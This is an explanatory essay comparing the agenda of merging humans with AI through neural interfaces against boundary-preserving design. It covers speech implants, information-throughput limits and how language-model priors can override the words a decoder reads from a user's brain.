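# Merging Human and Artificial Minds or Keeping Them Separate: Neural Interfaces, Extended Cognition and Boundary-Preserving Design

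## Two research agendas and the terms they use

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or does both. Most people who use one today have lost speech or movement to disease or injury, and the device restores some of it. Some researchers and company founders want to go much further and couple human thinking to artificial intelligence (AI), through implants or through constant joint work with AI programs. Others want people and AI systems to stay separate and cooperate through an interface with known limits. Both groups base their arguments on safety and on what is worth keeping in a human mind. They also use some of the same terms loosely. For example, "close coupling" can mean a link that is fast, intimate, or hard to get out of.

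### A message sent through an implant

Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. His speech failed while his thinking stayed clear, according to *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which helped fund the trial he joined. In 2023 surgeons placed four small electrode arrays in the part of his motor cortex that drives speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used the interface at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and averaged 56 words per minute, compared with 6.8 with an expert interpreter.

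To send a text message, Harrell tries to say the words. The electrodes record the firing of nearby neurons, and every 80 milliseconds a neural network converts the recording into probabilities for each sound of English. Language models then search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely sequence, and a large language model re-ranks the candidate sentences when he finishes. The result appears on a screen, where Harrell can correct it with his gaze or with a cursor he moves by imagining hand movements. He rates its accuracy, then pastes it into his messaging program. The decoder is the model that turns recorded neural signals into text, speech, movement or commands.

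Harrell rated 53.3% of the decoder's 183,060 sentences as exactly right and corrected another 12.9% himself. He marked 26.1% as mostly correct, including "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Because that sentence is good English, a friend reading it could not have told which part the decoder got wrong.

Joining the AI more closely to the person could save effort. A stronger language model, for example, could finish Harrell's sentences from fewer signals, which matters to someone with ALS. An implant could also pick up words that its user only imagines. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a 68-year-old woman, the first participant in a trial by the company Paradromics, who gave researchers marriage advice without moving her lips. Her surgeon, Matthew Willsey, compared the process to dictating a message on a cellphone. The comparison fits the decoding, but a phone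 picks up only what its owner says aloud.

The team building a neural interface has to choose where the AI should stop, and different teams could choose differently. Harrell's system already has some limits. The arrays record but do not stimulate, and he can edit what the language models propose. He can also switch on a "privacy mode", which keeps his data out of the researchers' files, though the decoder must still process his neural activity to produce words.

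### The basic terms

A neural interface has read access if it can record neural activity and write access if it can change that activity. Harrell's arrays have read access only. The words on his screen also affect his brain, but he reads them with his eyes and can look away.

Integration means coupling a person and an AI so closely that they share steps of perception, reasoning or decision. By that definition, Harrell's implant is a modest case, because he and the language models jointly determine the words it produces. A merge is the strongest form of integration, in which designers intend the AI to be part of the person rather than a separate party. Nobody has built one. A boundary-preserving interface lets a person and an AI cooperate while limiting what each can observe or change in the other.

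Alignment, the term that connects these devices to AI safety, means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves or affects want or would endorse. Advocates of integration and advocates of boundaries both say their designs help with alignment, but they disagree about whether a person is safer when the AI is part of their mind or separate from it.

### Five dimensions of coupling

Arguments about where a tool ends and a mind begins tend to stall on definitions. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by placing cells, brains, robots and human-AI pairs along several dimensions and comparing their positions. The same approach works for the link between a person and a machine, and five dimensions cover most of the disagreements.

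Throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which a user conveys intended information through an interface. It is much lower than the rate at which the hardware records data. Harrell's implant has 256 electrodes, each sampled 30,000 times a second, but he conveyed 2.90 bits per second in a test of cursor control. On a grid with larger targets, Card and colleagues measured a lower throughput with the neural cursor (1.67 bits per second) than with an ordinary eye tracker (2.59).

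Direction distinguishes read access from write access. Mutual adaptation is the extent to which person and machine each change to suit the other. In Harrell's case, the decoder kept retraining in the background as he used it, and he switched from voicing his words to mouthing them silently, which tired him less. His speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50.

Whoever can accept, change or reject the output before it takes effect has the final decision. For a pasted email, that person is clearly Harrell. He has less control in live conversation, because words appear on the screen as he speaks and a listener may read a wrong one before he can fix it.

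Reversibility is whether the person can end the link and return to how things were. Harrell's care partners connect the external hardware each day, in about 20 minutes, and can disconnect it. Removing the arrays would require surgery. Even a link that is easy to switch off can be very hard to give up. Without his, Harrell would go back to fewer than seven words a minute, a bigger drawback than the surgery.

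| | Notebook | Chatbot | Speech implant | Hypothetical merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Handwriting speed | Typing or talking speed | 56 words per minute in Harrell's daily use | Unknown; advocates hope for far more than speech |
| Direction | No neural access | No neural access | Read | Read and write |
| Mutual adaptation | Only the owner adapts | User learns what to ask; some systems store facts about the user | Decoder retrains; user changes how he speaks | Continuous on both sides |
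| Final decision | Owner | User, unless the user lets it act unattended | User, mostly after the words appear | Unclear, with no separate party to overrule |
| Reversibility | Close it | Close it, though habits may stay | Unplug daily; surgery to remove | Removal would take away part of the person |

The columns do not follow a neat order from loose to tight coupling. The speech implant sits inside the skull, yet its user keeps more control over the final decision than someone who lets a chatbot answer email unattended. The notebook scores low on nearly everything, but a person who relies on one for memory might struggle without it. This is why Andy Clark and David Chalmers used a notebook to argue for extended cognition, the thesis that mental processes can include things outside the brain and body. Whether a BCI couples people to AI "more closely" than a chatbot does therefore depends on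 the dimension being compared. It does so on direction, but who decides depends mostly on the software rather than the electrodes.

### From symbiosis to membranes

The wish to couple minds and computers predates the hardware for doing so. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly". He wanted an exchange fast enough to keep up with thought, not a connection through electrodes. At the time, a person with a problem might spend a day with a programmer and wait a week for the printout. The obstacles Licklider listed included computer time-sharing, memory and programming languages.

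Licklider had limited evidence that computers would help people think. In 1957 he logged his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that one subject, himself, was a poor sample. Still, the log gave some reason to have machines do the preparatory work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

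Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two arrangements that he thought people might confuse with it. A tool that lengthens the arm or sharpens the eye is only an extension, since the person supplies all the initiative. In a nearly automatic system, people do only what the engineers failed to automate. Symbiosis needed a person and a machine that each contributed something different. Licklider did not expect it to last. People would supply the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its work. He guessed that symbiosis would be useful for 15 years, then added that it might be 10 or 500. He did not say what role people would have after that, which modern proposals for a merge have to explain.

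Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out a research program to improve people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He described an architect working at a three-foot screen with a computer "clerk". The clerk redraws the hillside as the architect excavates it, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

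In the framework chapter of *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as a single system. He held that the amplified intelligence belongs to that whole system and not to the person alone. To show how much a tool matters, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slower and less precise. He asked what kind of record-keeping and government a civilization with only brick-pencils would have developed. But he also divided the system into a human domain and an artifact domain, with the "man-machine interface" as the boundary between them. These two views are compatible, since a person with a computer can be treated as one system when measuring performance and as two parties when asking who did what.

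Elon Musk and several co-founders started Neuralink in 2016 with the declared long-term purpose of merging people with AI. The term "merge", which had been a figure of speech for tight coupling, now described the goal of an engineering program that involved surgery.

The work on boundaries came later and started from a gap in bargaining theory, which Andrew Critch (2022) described in *«Boundaries», Part 1*. Standard models assume that each side has a fixed fallback if talks fail, but a fallback stays fixed only if something protects it from the other side. For many people, their home provides that protection. Critch generalized from homes to membranes in general, such as skin, firewalls and national borders, and proposed that whether AI causes human extinction depends on whether certain boundaries hold, including those of the human body and mind.

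*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* gathers related ideas that others were already working on. Scott Garrabrant had developed a mathematical way to separate an agent from its world, and Mark Miller worked on computer security in which each process gets only the permissions it should have. The compilation also notes that being able to observe something resembles a read privilege, and being able to control it resembles a write privilege. This comparison connects the work to implants, because ordinarily only the person holds these privileges over their own mind, and a BCI gives a machine a share of them.

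### Enhancement, merge and alignment aid

People who discuss BCIs in connection with AI have at least three different hopes for them. Borg and Sandberg first distinguished these hopes in an unpublished draft.

Enhancement would use the interface to make people more capable, by adding a new sense or by improving memory or reasoning. The person's mind would remain the only one involved, and cleverer humans would, it is hoped, cope better with advanced AI. A merge would join the person and the AI so that the AI is no longer a separate, rival party. Both would need write access to the brain as well as read access, along with large advances in implants and surgery.

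Alignment aid is a more modest idea. It uses brain recordings as training data to teach an AI system more about what people think and want than their words reveal. Someone judging an AI's answer now might press a button for yes or no, whereas a recording could in principle show that the same person found the answer funny, slightly distasteful and mostly right. Borg and Sandberg had in mind learning human values specifically, but the term has since broadened. Alignment aid would require only read access, and sensors outside the skull might be enough. The difficulty is establishing which pattern of brain activity means approval, because a system trained on the wrong pattern would pursue the wrong goal.

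Harrell's implant fits none of the three categories because it restores an ability he had lost, and the categories sort BCIs only by their bearing on AI. People cite medical results in support of a merge, but Harrell's rate of 56 words a minute is excellent evidence about decoding speech from motor cortex and much weaker evidence about sharing thoughts with a machine, which no comparable trial has tested.

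A workshop in January 2023 produced a finer list. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, 16 researchers spent two hours sorting ideas into six clusters:

- BCIs that extract human knowledge
- neurotechnology that enhances people
- studies of how humans form values
- cyborgism, in which a person and an AI interleave their thinking
- emulation of whole brains on computers
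- BCIs that supply a reward signal for training AI

The participants ranked the approaches with the greatest likely benefit for alignment as the least feasible and the slowest to develop, and they worried that advanced AI would arrive first. Cyborgism was an exception, since they rated it hard to develop but didn't expect a large benefit. These are quick impressions from a self-selected group, and the organizers ranked the approaches by cost themselves when nobody volunteered to do it. The worry about timing deserves more weight than the rankings because it rests on the well-known fact that implants, unlike software, require surgery, trials and regulatory approval.

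### Who works on what

The neural-interface teams with the strongest results so far are medical. A University of California, Davis, group led by Sergey Stavisky and David Brandman built Harrell's system. Paradromics and its partner hospitals plan to recruit up to 10 people. Vikash Gilja, Paradromics' chief scientific officer, foresees a broader population benefiting, according to News India Times, but his example was people who have had certain kinds of stroke. The companies that explicitly aim to merge human and artificial minds are Neuralink and Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Others pursue integration without implants, through language models or headsets that alter what the wearer sees.

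On the boundary side, Critch and Garrabrant have supplied much of the theory, and David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad", has tried to turn it into a safety specification. He has called defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings his favorite target for AI, because it requires far less than teaching a machine the whole of human values. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a 2024 dialogue, his interviewer reduces the plan to locating the important boundaries in the world and then somehow protecting them, but this summary doesn't explain how they would be protected.

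The two agendas do not divide researchers into opposed camps. Dalrymple also gave the keynote at the 2023 neurotechnology workshop, and the boundary agenda does not rule out implants. When a reader of the compilation objected that surgeons cross a patient's boundary for good reasons, the reply was that surgery does not violate the boundary of a patient who has consented, but that consent does not settle every case.

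A paper can also describe a person and an AI as one system while keeping the person in control. Piumsomboon (2026), in *Self++*, treats the wearer of an augmented- or virtual-reality headset and an AI assistant as one coupled system, an idea he traces back to Licklider and Engelbart. The assistant has no access to the wearer's neurons, but it can change what the wearer sees, and therefore the evidence they reason from. Piumsomboon therefore requires that the system show its intentions and limits, and that the user can always contest or override what it does. In one role he describes, an AI worker drafts an air traffic control queue, and a human manager approves the draft and can reverse any clearance before it goes to a pilot.

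## How much information passes between a brain and a computer

Of the five dimensions of coupling, throughput matters most to the argument for a merge. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised on October 30, 2026, that the output of Neuralink's implant would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" in a few years. Any gain in speed would help a person who cannot speak. Everyone else would benefit only if the implant could carry more information than speech does and they had more to send.

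### From a neuron to a word

When Harrell tries to say a word, neurons still fire in the strip of cortex that once controlled his lips, tongue and larynx. Each firing, or spike, is a voltage pulse about a thousandth of a second long. An electrode must be within roughly a tenth of a millimeter of a cell to tell its spikes from the background, and at that distance it often picks up spikes from several cells at once.

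Most of what the electrodes record is unrelated to what Harrell wants to say. Software filters the recording and reduces each short slice of time to a few numbers per electrode, such as how often the voltage crossed a threshold and how much power the signal had at high frequencies. Engineers call these numbers features, and the decoder uses only them. It outputs a probability for each sound when decoding speech, as in Harrell's case, or a direction and speed when controlling a cursor.

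The decoder learns that mapping from examples for which the engineers already know the right answer. Kenneth Shock, the second participant in Neuralink's speech trial, worked through prompted sentences aloud, then by mouthing them, then without moving, according to Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026). Once the system is running, the user sees or hears the output and adjusts. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, point out that this feedback can change the neural activity, so the mapping may shift while the decoder is still learning it.

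The fastest speech implants decode attempted movement. This is a good starting point because, as Khajehnejad and colleagues explain, commands to the mouth tend to have a compact, orderly layout in the cortex, whereas the meanings of words are spread over much more of it.

### Where to put the sensors

Designers can place a sensor inside the cortex, on its surface, in a nearby blood vessel, or outside the head. Khajehnejad and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every respect. Sensors closer to the cells usually record a sharper signal from a smaller area, but they require more surgery.

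| Method | Resolution | Coverage | Surgery and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating electrodes (Utah array, Neuralink's N1) | Spikes from single cells and small groups | A few millimeters of cortex around each implant site | Surgeons open the skull and electrodes enter the brain; bleeding, infection, scarring |
| Surface electrodes (standard grids, Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7) | Summed activity of many cells, timed to the millisecond | Several centimeters of cortex | Surgeons open the skull but leave brain tissue intact; bleeding, infection |
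| Blood-vessel electrodes (Synchron's Stentrode) | Weaker and less specific summed activity | Tissue next to a suitable vessel | A catheter carries the device in through a vein; clotting |
| Scalp electrodes (EEG) | Fast signals that the skull blurs over centimeters | Most of the brain's outer surface | None |
| Functional ultrasound | Fine spatial detail, but it tracks blood flow, which lags firing by seconds | Slices that reach deep into the brain | Often an opening or a special window in the skull |

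Keeping the device outside the head greatly reduces speed. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a commercial device that needs no surgery and measured less than 0.5 bits per second, compared with roughly 5 to 6 for an ordinary mouse.

Decoding a message of a few bits per second still requires a high-resolution sensor, because the decoder has to find a small signal among many irrelevant ones before it can discard the rest. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle compares the problem to a police speed camera: a license plate holds only a handful of characters, but nobody could read it from an eight-pixel photograph. The comparison holds up, though Angle has an interest in this conclusion because his company, Paradromics, makes high-resolution implants.

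### What counts as a bit

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Researchers usually score a BCI by its information transfer rate. If the user picks among N targets and hits the intended one with probability P, each selection conveys

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

bits. The first term is what a perfect selection would convey, and the other two subtract the doubt that errors leave behind. Multiplying B by the number of selections per second gives the rate. As *Comparing P300 flashing paradigms in online typing with language models* sets out, the formula requires that every target be equally likely and that mistakes fall evenly on all the wrong targets.

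A user who selects one of 36 squares with a cursor every two seconds, with 95% accuracy, transmits 2.3 bits per second. With perfect accuracy, each selection would carry log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits. The two error terms subtract 0.07 and 0.47 bits, leaving 4.63 bits per selection.

Some teams use a harsher score. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* subtracts the number of failed trials from the number of successful ones, multiplies the difference by log₂ N and divides by the total time. At 95% accuracy the grid user again scores 2.3 bits per second. At 50% accuracy the standard formula still gives 0.8, while the harsher one gives zero. Zero is closer to what the user would experience, because at that accuracy there is, on average, one mistake to undo for every correct selection.

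These choices make published rates hard to compare, and most teams don't publish one. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* found that only 9 of 112 studies of implanted devices reported an information transfer rate.

Neuralink has reported cursor rates far above the 2.90 bits per second in Harrell's peer-reviewed trial. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one participant, Nick, passed 10 bits per second within his first week. Neuralink puts able-bodied mouse users at 8 to 10, but the Brainfingers study measured mouse users at only 5 to 6. A mouse is much the same device in both cases, so most of that difference probably comes from the tests and the people taking them. Nick's score supports the claim that he can match mouse users on Neuralink's own test, but it does not show that his implant is more than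 three times as fast as Harrell's.

### Neuralink's 75 words per minute

Neuralink announced its fastest speech result in a post on X on October 28, 2026. In the first week of use, one participant reached 75 words per minute with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and 5.8% of the words were wrong. *«Телепатия» (2026)*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that Neuralink called this speed comparable to ordinary conversation but gave no direct comparison.

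Converting words into bits requires an assumption about how much information a word carries. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses five characters per word and one bit per character. One bit is enough for a choice among 26 letters because English is so predictable that a reader can guess many letters from the ones before. On this assumption, 75 words per minute is 6.25 bits per second, or 5.9 if only the correct words count. The 5.9 figure is slightly too high because the listener doesn't know which words are wrong.

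An expert typist at 120 words per minute conveys 10 bits per second on the same scale, and a narrator at 160 words per minute conveys about 13. The New York Times (2024) reports that the average typist types 51 words per minute, which works out to 4.3 bits per second. Neuralink's participant was therefore faster than an average typist and reached a little under half the rate of comfortable speech.

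The standard formula would give a much higher rate because it treats all words, even "the" and "aardvark", as equally likely. With 125,000 targets and 94.2% accuracy, each word is worth 15.6 bits and the rate is 19.5 bits per second. The narrator's rate would also rise, to 45 bits per second, so the implant would look faster but be no closer to speech.

Earlier results give the figure some context. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces (2026)* lists two from 2023, one from a participant called T12, who had penetrating electrodes, and one from Bravo-3, who had a surface grid. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* covers Harrell's first months. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) lists 99.2% word accuracy for his later home use, when he copied prompted sentences. Blackwell (2026) describes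 a *Nature Neuroscience* study from March 2026 in which T18, a man with a spinal cord injury, typed by imagining taps on a keyboard. Each row below describes one person, and the last column assumes one bit per character and counts only correct words.

| Participant and year | Vocabulary | Words wrong | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T12, 2023 | 125,000 words | 23.8% | 62 | 3.9 |
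| Bravo-3, 2023 | 1,024 words | 25.5% | 78 | 4.9 |
| Harrell, first months | 125,000 words | 2.5% | 32 | 2.6 |
| Harrell, 2026 | 125,000 words | 0.8% when copying | 56 at home | 4.6 |
| T18, 2026 | Letter by letter | 1.6% | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, 2026 (company's figures) | 125,000 words | 5.8% | 75 | 5.9 |

Neuralink's prototype is slightly slower than Bravo-3 was in 2023, although El Español describes it as faster than other projects. But Bravo-3 got one word in four wrong, and Neuralink's advance is to combine similar speed with a large vocabulary and far fewer errors. The accuracy is plausible for a first week, since Harrell's decoder reached 90.2% accuracy with the full vocabulary on its second day and later held 97.5%. His 56 words per minute, however, is an average over nearly two years of ordinary life, which is much harder to achieve than a good first week.

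Words per minute also doesn't measure what makes conversation feel natural. Yang et al. describe how Littlejohn et al. and Wairagkar et al. produced continuous synthetic speech from attempted speech in 2025. Being able to interrupt or change tone with such a system may matter more to a person than faster text.

Neuralink's N1 implant carries 1,024 electrodes on thin, flexible threads that a surgical robot inserts into the cortex, according to Basenor's *Neuralink's ALS Patient Kenneth Can Think to Speak Again*. Tesla North reports that the company had 21 participants across its trials by January 2026. Its speech trial, VOICE, is an early feasibility study with a planned enrollment of six, according to DecenTrialz's *VOICE*. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists a start date of October 2025 and a completion date of October 2028, with results due a year later.

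The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the speech system a Breakthrough Device Designation in May 2025, Ta Nea reports. The designation speeds up review but is not an approval. At the end of October 2026, Neuralink's implants were still research devices that no regulator had approved, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Управління iPhone силою думки*. The company's target for VOICE is 140 words per minute, Tesla North reports. That would be close to the speed of ordinary speech.

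### Whether thought is waiting for a faster way out

Musk's case for going beyond speech is that people think faster than they can express themselves. "We have a bandwidth problem," he said in 2018, blaming slow fingers. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think he is wrong about the bottleneck. They estimate that human behavior has a throughput of about 10 bits per second, and they argue that thinking sets this limit.

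One way to measure how fast a person sends information is to count the different outcomes they could have brought about in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference. A typist who hits a key slightly harder, for example, has not sent more information. By this measure, an expert typist sends 10 bits per second. A professional player of the video game StarCraft also sends about 10, because the player acts very fast but chooses among fewer options.

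Fingers and tongues could still limit the rate in those cases, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that hardly use them. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. Tommy Cherry memorized his cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed 4.9. Neither rate is far higher than the typist's, so slow muscles don't seem to be holding back a much faster mind.

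The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 to 50, with reading at 28 to 45. It lists listening to English at 13 and speech at 39 because the two estimates make different assumptions about how predictable language is. This variation doesn't support the idea of a vast hidden surplus of information. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so a three- or fourfold error in the behavioral figure barely changes the gap between the two rates.

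Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system, according to a summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Standing up or recovering from a stumble takes constant corrections that no typing test can measure. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. His objection therefore gives little support to Musk, whose complaint was about communicating with computers.

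Bandwidth matters more for someone who wants to control a robotic body. Angle calculates that describing a simple posture takes about 465 bits per second if each of 14 joint groups is specified independently, with 10 possible positions and 10 updates a second. A person reaching for a cup chooses far less than that and leaves the rest to reflexes and practiced routines. Angle's better argument is about experience. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralyzed person could direct an exoskeleton with a few spoken commands, and he replies that many people want to feel that they are moving. Similarly, he argues that a spoken description of a child's face is no substitute for seeing it. These are good reasons to build implants that carry more information, but they don't show that slow output is holding back anyone's thoughts. Angle himself jokes that, if the estimate is right, our thinking may be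 the part most in need of replacement.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that every measurement so far comes from people acting through an ordinary body on a fixed task, so a faster internal stream of plans or meanings could exist undetected. The cubing result makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because the competitor still has to use what he took in, and information that never affects a person's actions or reports is not counted.

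An implant might pick up some of that uncounted activity. Jiang's examples include a word someone prepares and then drops, and an emotion the person has not yet acknowledged. Recording these would give the machine more information about its user without increasing throughput, which includes only what the user means to convey. Jiang expects that as recording improves, selecting and confirming a message will take up a larger share of the total time.

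Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and they suggest that he use a telephone instead. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit. His "may" is appropriate because nobody knows what causes the limit. On present evidence, implants have much more potential to restore speech to people who have lost it than to speed up communication for people who can already talk.

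### Why writing lags behind reading

A merge would also need the machine to send information into the brain. A screen already does this through the eyes, so an implant would have to compete with it. Zheng and Meister estimate that the roughly one million fibers leaving one eye can carry up to 100 million bits per second, and a person reading text takes in 28 to 45 bits per second of meaning.

Writing information to the brain is a different engineering problem from reading it. A computer interprets the signals read from a brain, and engineers can retrain it overnight, but the brain itself has to interpret any signals written to it. Training data is also harder to collect for writing. A team decoding speech can show a participant a sentence and record the resulting brain activity, while a team stimulating the cortex has to ask the participant after each trial what the stimulation felt like.

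Electrical stimulation is also imprecise. Current from an electrode spreads through the tissue and activates a mixture of cells, including fibers that only pass through the area. Natural activity depends on which cells fire and when, and no existing implant can reproduce that pattern cell by cell. Stronger stimulation reaches more cells but can damage tissue or set off a seizure. It also drowns out the tiny voltages that nearby electrodes record, which makes it difficult to stimulate and record in the same place at the same time.

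The successes so far are in the senses, where scientists know roughly what each location encodes. Cochlear implants restore useful hearing with about two dozen electrodes or fewer, because position along the inner ear corresponds to pitch and the brain can learn to make up for missing detail. Vision has been harder to restore. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of work, all patients with retinal implants remained legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. But in a trial published in 2025, PRIMA, a light-powered chip with only a few hundred pixels that surgeons place under the retina, let most participants with advanced macular degeneration read letters again.

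Knowledge and skills have no such map. Jiang argues that a skill like playing the piano could not be copied from one brain to another, because it depends on the player's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. A pattern of brain activity from one pianist would have to fit another person's body. Stimulation might help someone learn faster, but they would still have to practice. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write factual knowledge.

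Angle suggests that the brain may hold compressed representations somewhere between the raw senses and conscious decisions. An implant could stimulate these to create a rich experience with relatively little data, which would avoid part of the problem. This is a reasonable research idea, but it depends on finding those representations and learning how to activate them.

### Reaching more neurons

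The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons. Even if each of the N1's 1,024 electrodes picked up several cells, the implant would reach only a few thousand of them, or fewer than one in 10 million. Adding electrodes is difficult because each one displaces tissue, risks damaging a blood vessel and can provoke scarring that weakens its signal. Each channel also needs electronics that use power and give off heat, and an implant can safely warm the surrounding brain only slightly.

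Adding electrodes also brings diminishing returns. According to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, decoding improves with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so each doubling yields roughly the same gain. Ten more doublings would take Neuralink's device past a million electrodes. More coverage could still allow recording from brain areas that current implants miss, which may matter more than recording from the motor cortex in finer detail.

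Merge Labs wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. In principle, molecules could reach far more cells than wires can. When the company announced itself in January 2026, with about $250 million from investors including OpenAI, it said it would exchange information using ultrasound or other signals that travel deep into the brain, and would avoid putting implants into brain tissue.

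Published demonstrations are a long way behind that plan. Yang and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to September 2026, found that functional ultrasound research on language had reached only brain mapping and feasibility studies, without established decoding of what a person was trying to say. Ultrasound that tracks blood flow is also too slow to follow individual speech sounds. Molecules that respond directly to a neuron's firing could be faster, but getting them into human neurons might require gene therapy, which would need its own safety trials and could be harder to reverse than an implant is to remove.

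## When AI interprets or completes what the user intends

Even a good implant gives a computer only limited information about what the user wants, and engineers increasingly use AI to fill in the rest. A language model can correct the words that a decoder produces. A copilot, software that estimates the user's goal, can help steer a cursor or a robot arm toward it. An agent can carry out a whole task from one short command. Each gets more done with the same brain signal by having the AI determine more of the result.

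### Correcting the decoder's words

A speech decoder has two kinds of evidence about what someone is trying to say: the signals it has just received, and what people generally say. Engineers combine them with Bayes' rule:

P(text | signals) ∝ P(signals | text) × P(text)

The term on the left is the probability that the user meant a particular text, given the recording. P(signals | text) measures how well the recording fits that text. P(text), the prior, is how likely the text was before the recording, and a language model estimates it from the writing in its training data. The decoder multiplies the two for every candidate text, then scales the results so they add up to one.

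Suppose a caregiver asks a man with ALS whether he is comfortable, and he tries to say "no". The signals favor "no" over "yes" by 3 to 2. The language model's odds, based on how people usually answer that question, favor "yes" by 9 to 1. Multiplying these gives "yes" a score of 2 × 9 = 18 and "no" a score of 3 × 1 = 3, so the system displays "yes" with a confidence of 18/21, or about 86%.

The arithmetic is sound. If he really does answer "yes" nine times in ten, a decoder that ignored this would make more mistakes overall. But the language model also changes which mistakes occur. Suppose his signals always favor one word by just 3 to 2, and that word is the correct one in 60% of attempts. Signals alone would give the right answer 60% of the time, whichever word he meant. With the language model, the system displays "yes" every time, so it is right 90% of the time, but the man can no longer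 say "no". His throughput is zero because nothing he does affects the screen.

Stronger signals solve the problem. If a recording favors "no" by 50 to 1, the system displays "no" with 85% confidence. Engineers can also reduce the language model's weight by raising P(text) to a power below one. With a power of one half, the model's odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, and confidence in the mistaken "yes" drops to 67%. The answer is still wrong, but a system that checked any answer below 80% with the user would now ask the user to confirm it.

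Harrell's decoder applies the same principle to whole sentences. *A Lost Voice Regained* describes an early version that ranked the 100 most likely sentences by combining scores from the neural network, the vocabulary search and the large language model. A speech program then read the top-ranked sentence aloud in a voice the engineers had built from old recordings of Harrell, including podcasts. When the decoder gets a sentence wrong, the error is harder for a listener to suspect because the sentence comes out in Harrell's own voice.

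Even the choice of vocabulary is a kind of prior, because a decoder limited to 50 words gives every other word a probability of zero. It can't choose those words by mistake, but the user can't say them either. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) reports 99.6% word accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary in Harrell's first session, after 30 minutes. His early accuracy with the full vocabulary was 90.2%.

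*Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) argues that AI decoders raise throughput while letting people form sentences "in their own idiolect and style". The claim about style is largely true of Harrell, who attempts every word, but it becomes less true as the user supplies less of the sentence.

Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, consider systems in which the user supplies very little input. A BCI might detect only a topic and whether the user agrees or refuses, and a language model would then write the full reply in the user's style. Or the BCI might detect something like frustration, which the model could interpret as a request for help, a wish to change tasks or physical discomfort, depending on what had happened before. They call the resulting loss of agency "agency erosion in translation". The BCI reduces a mixed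 state of mind to a simple code, then the language model expands that code into whatever is plausible given its training, in text smooth enough to hide the gaps.

Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but the mechanism is the same as in the "yes" and "no" example. With less signal, the prior has more influence. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov suggest training the model on the user's own writing to preserve their phrasing and humor. This would make P(text) fit the person better, which should reduce errors. It would help least when someone says something out of character, such as a changed opinion of a friend or a treatment, because a model trained on their past writing would give the new opinion a lower probability.

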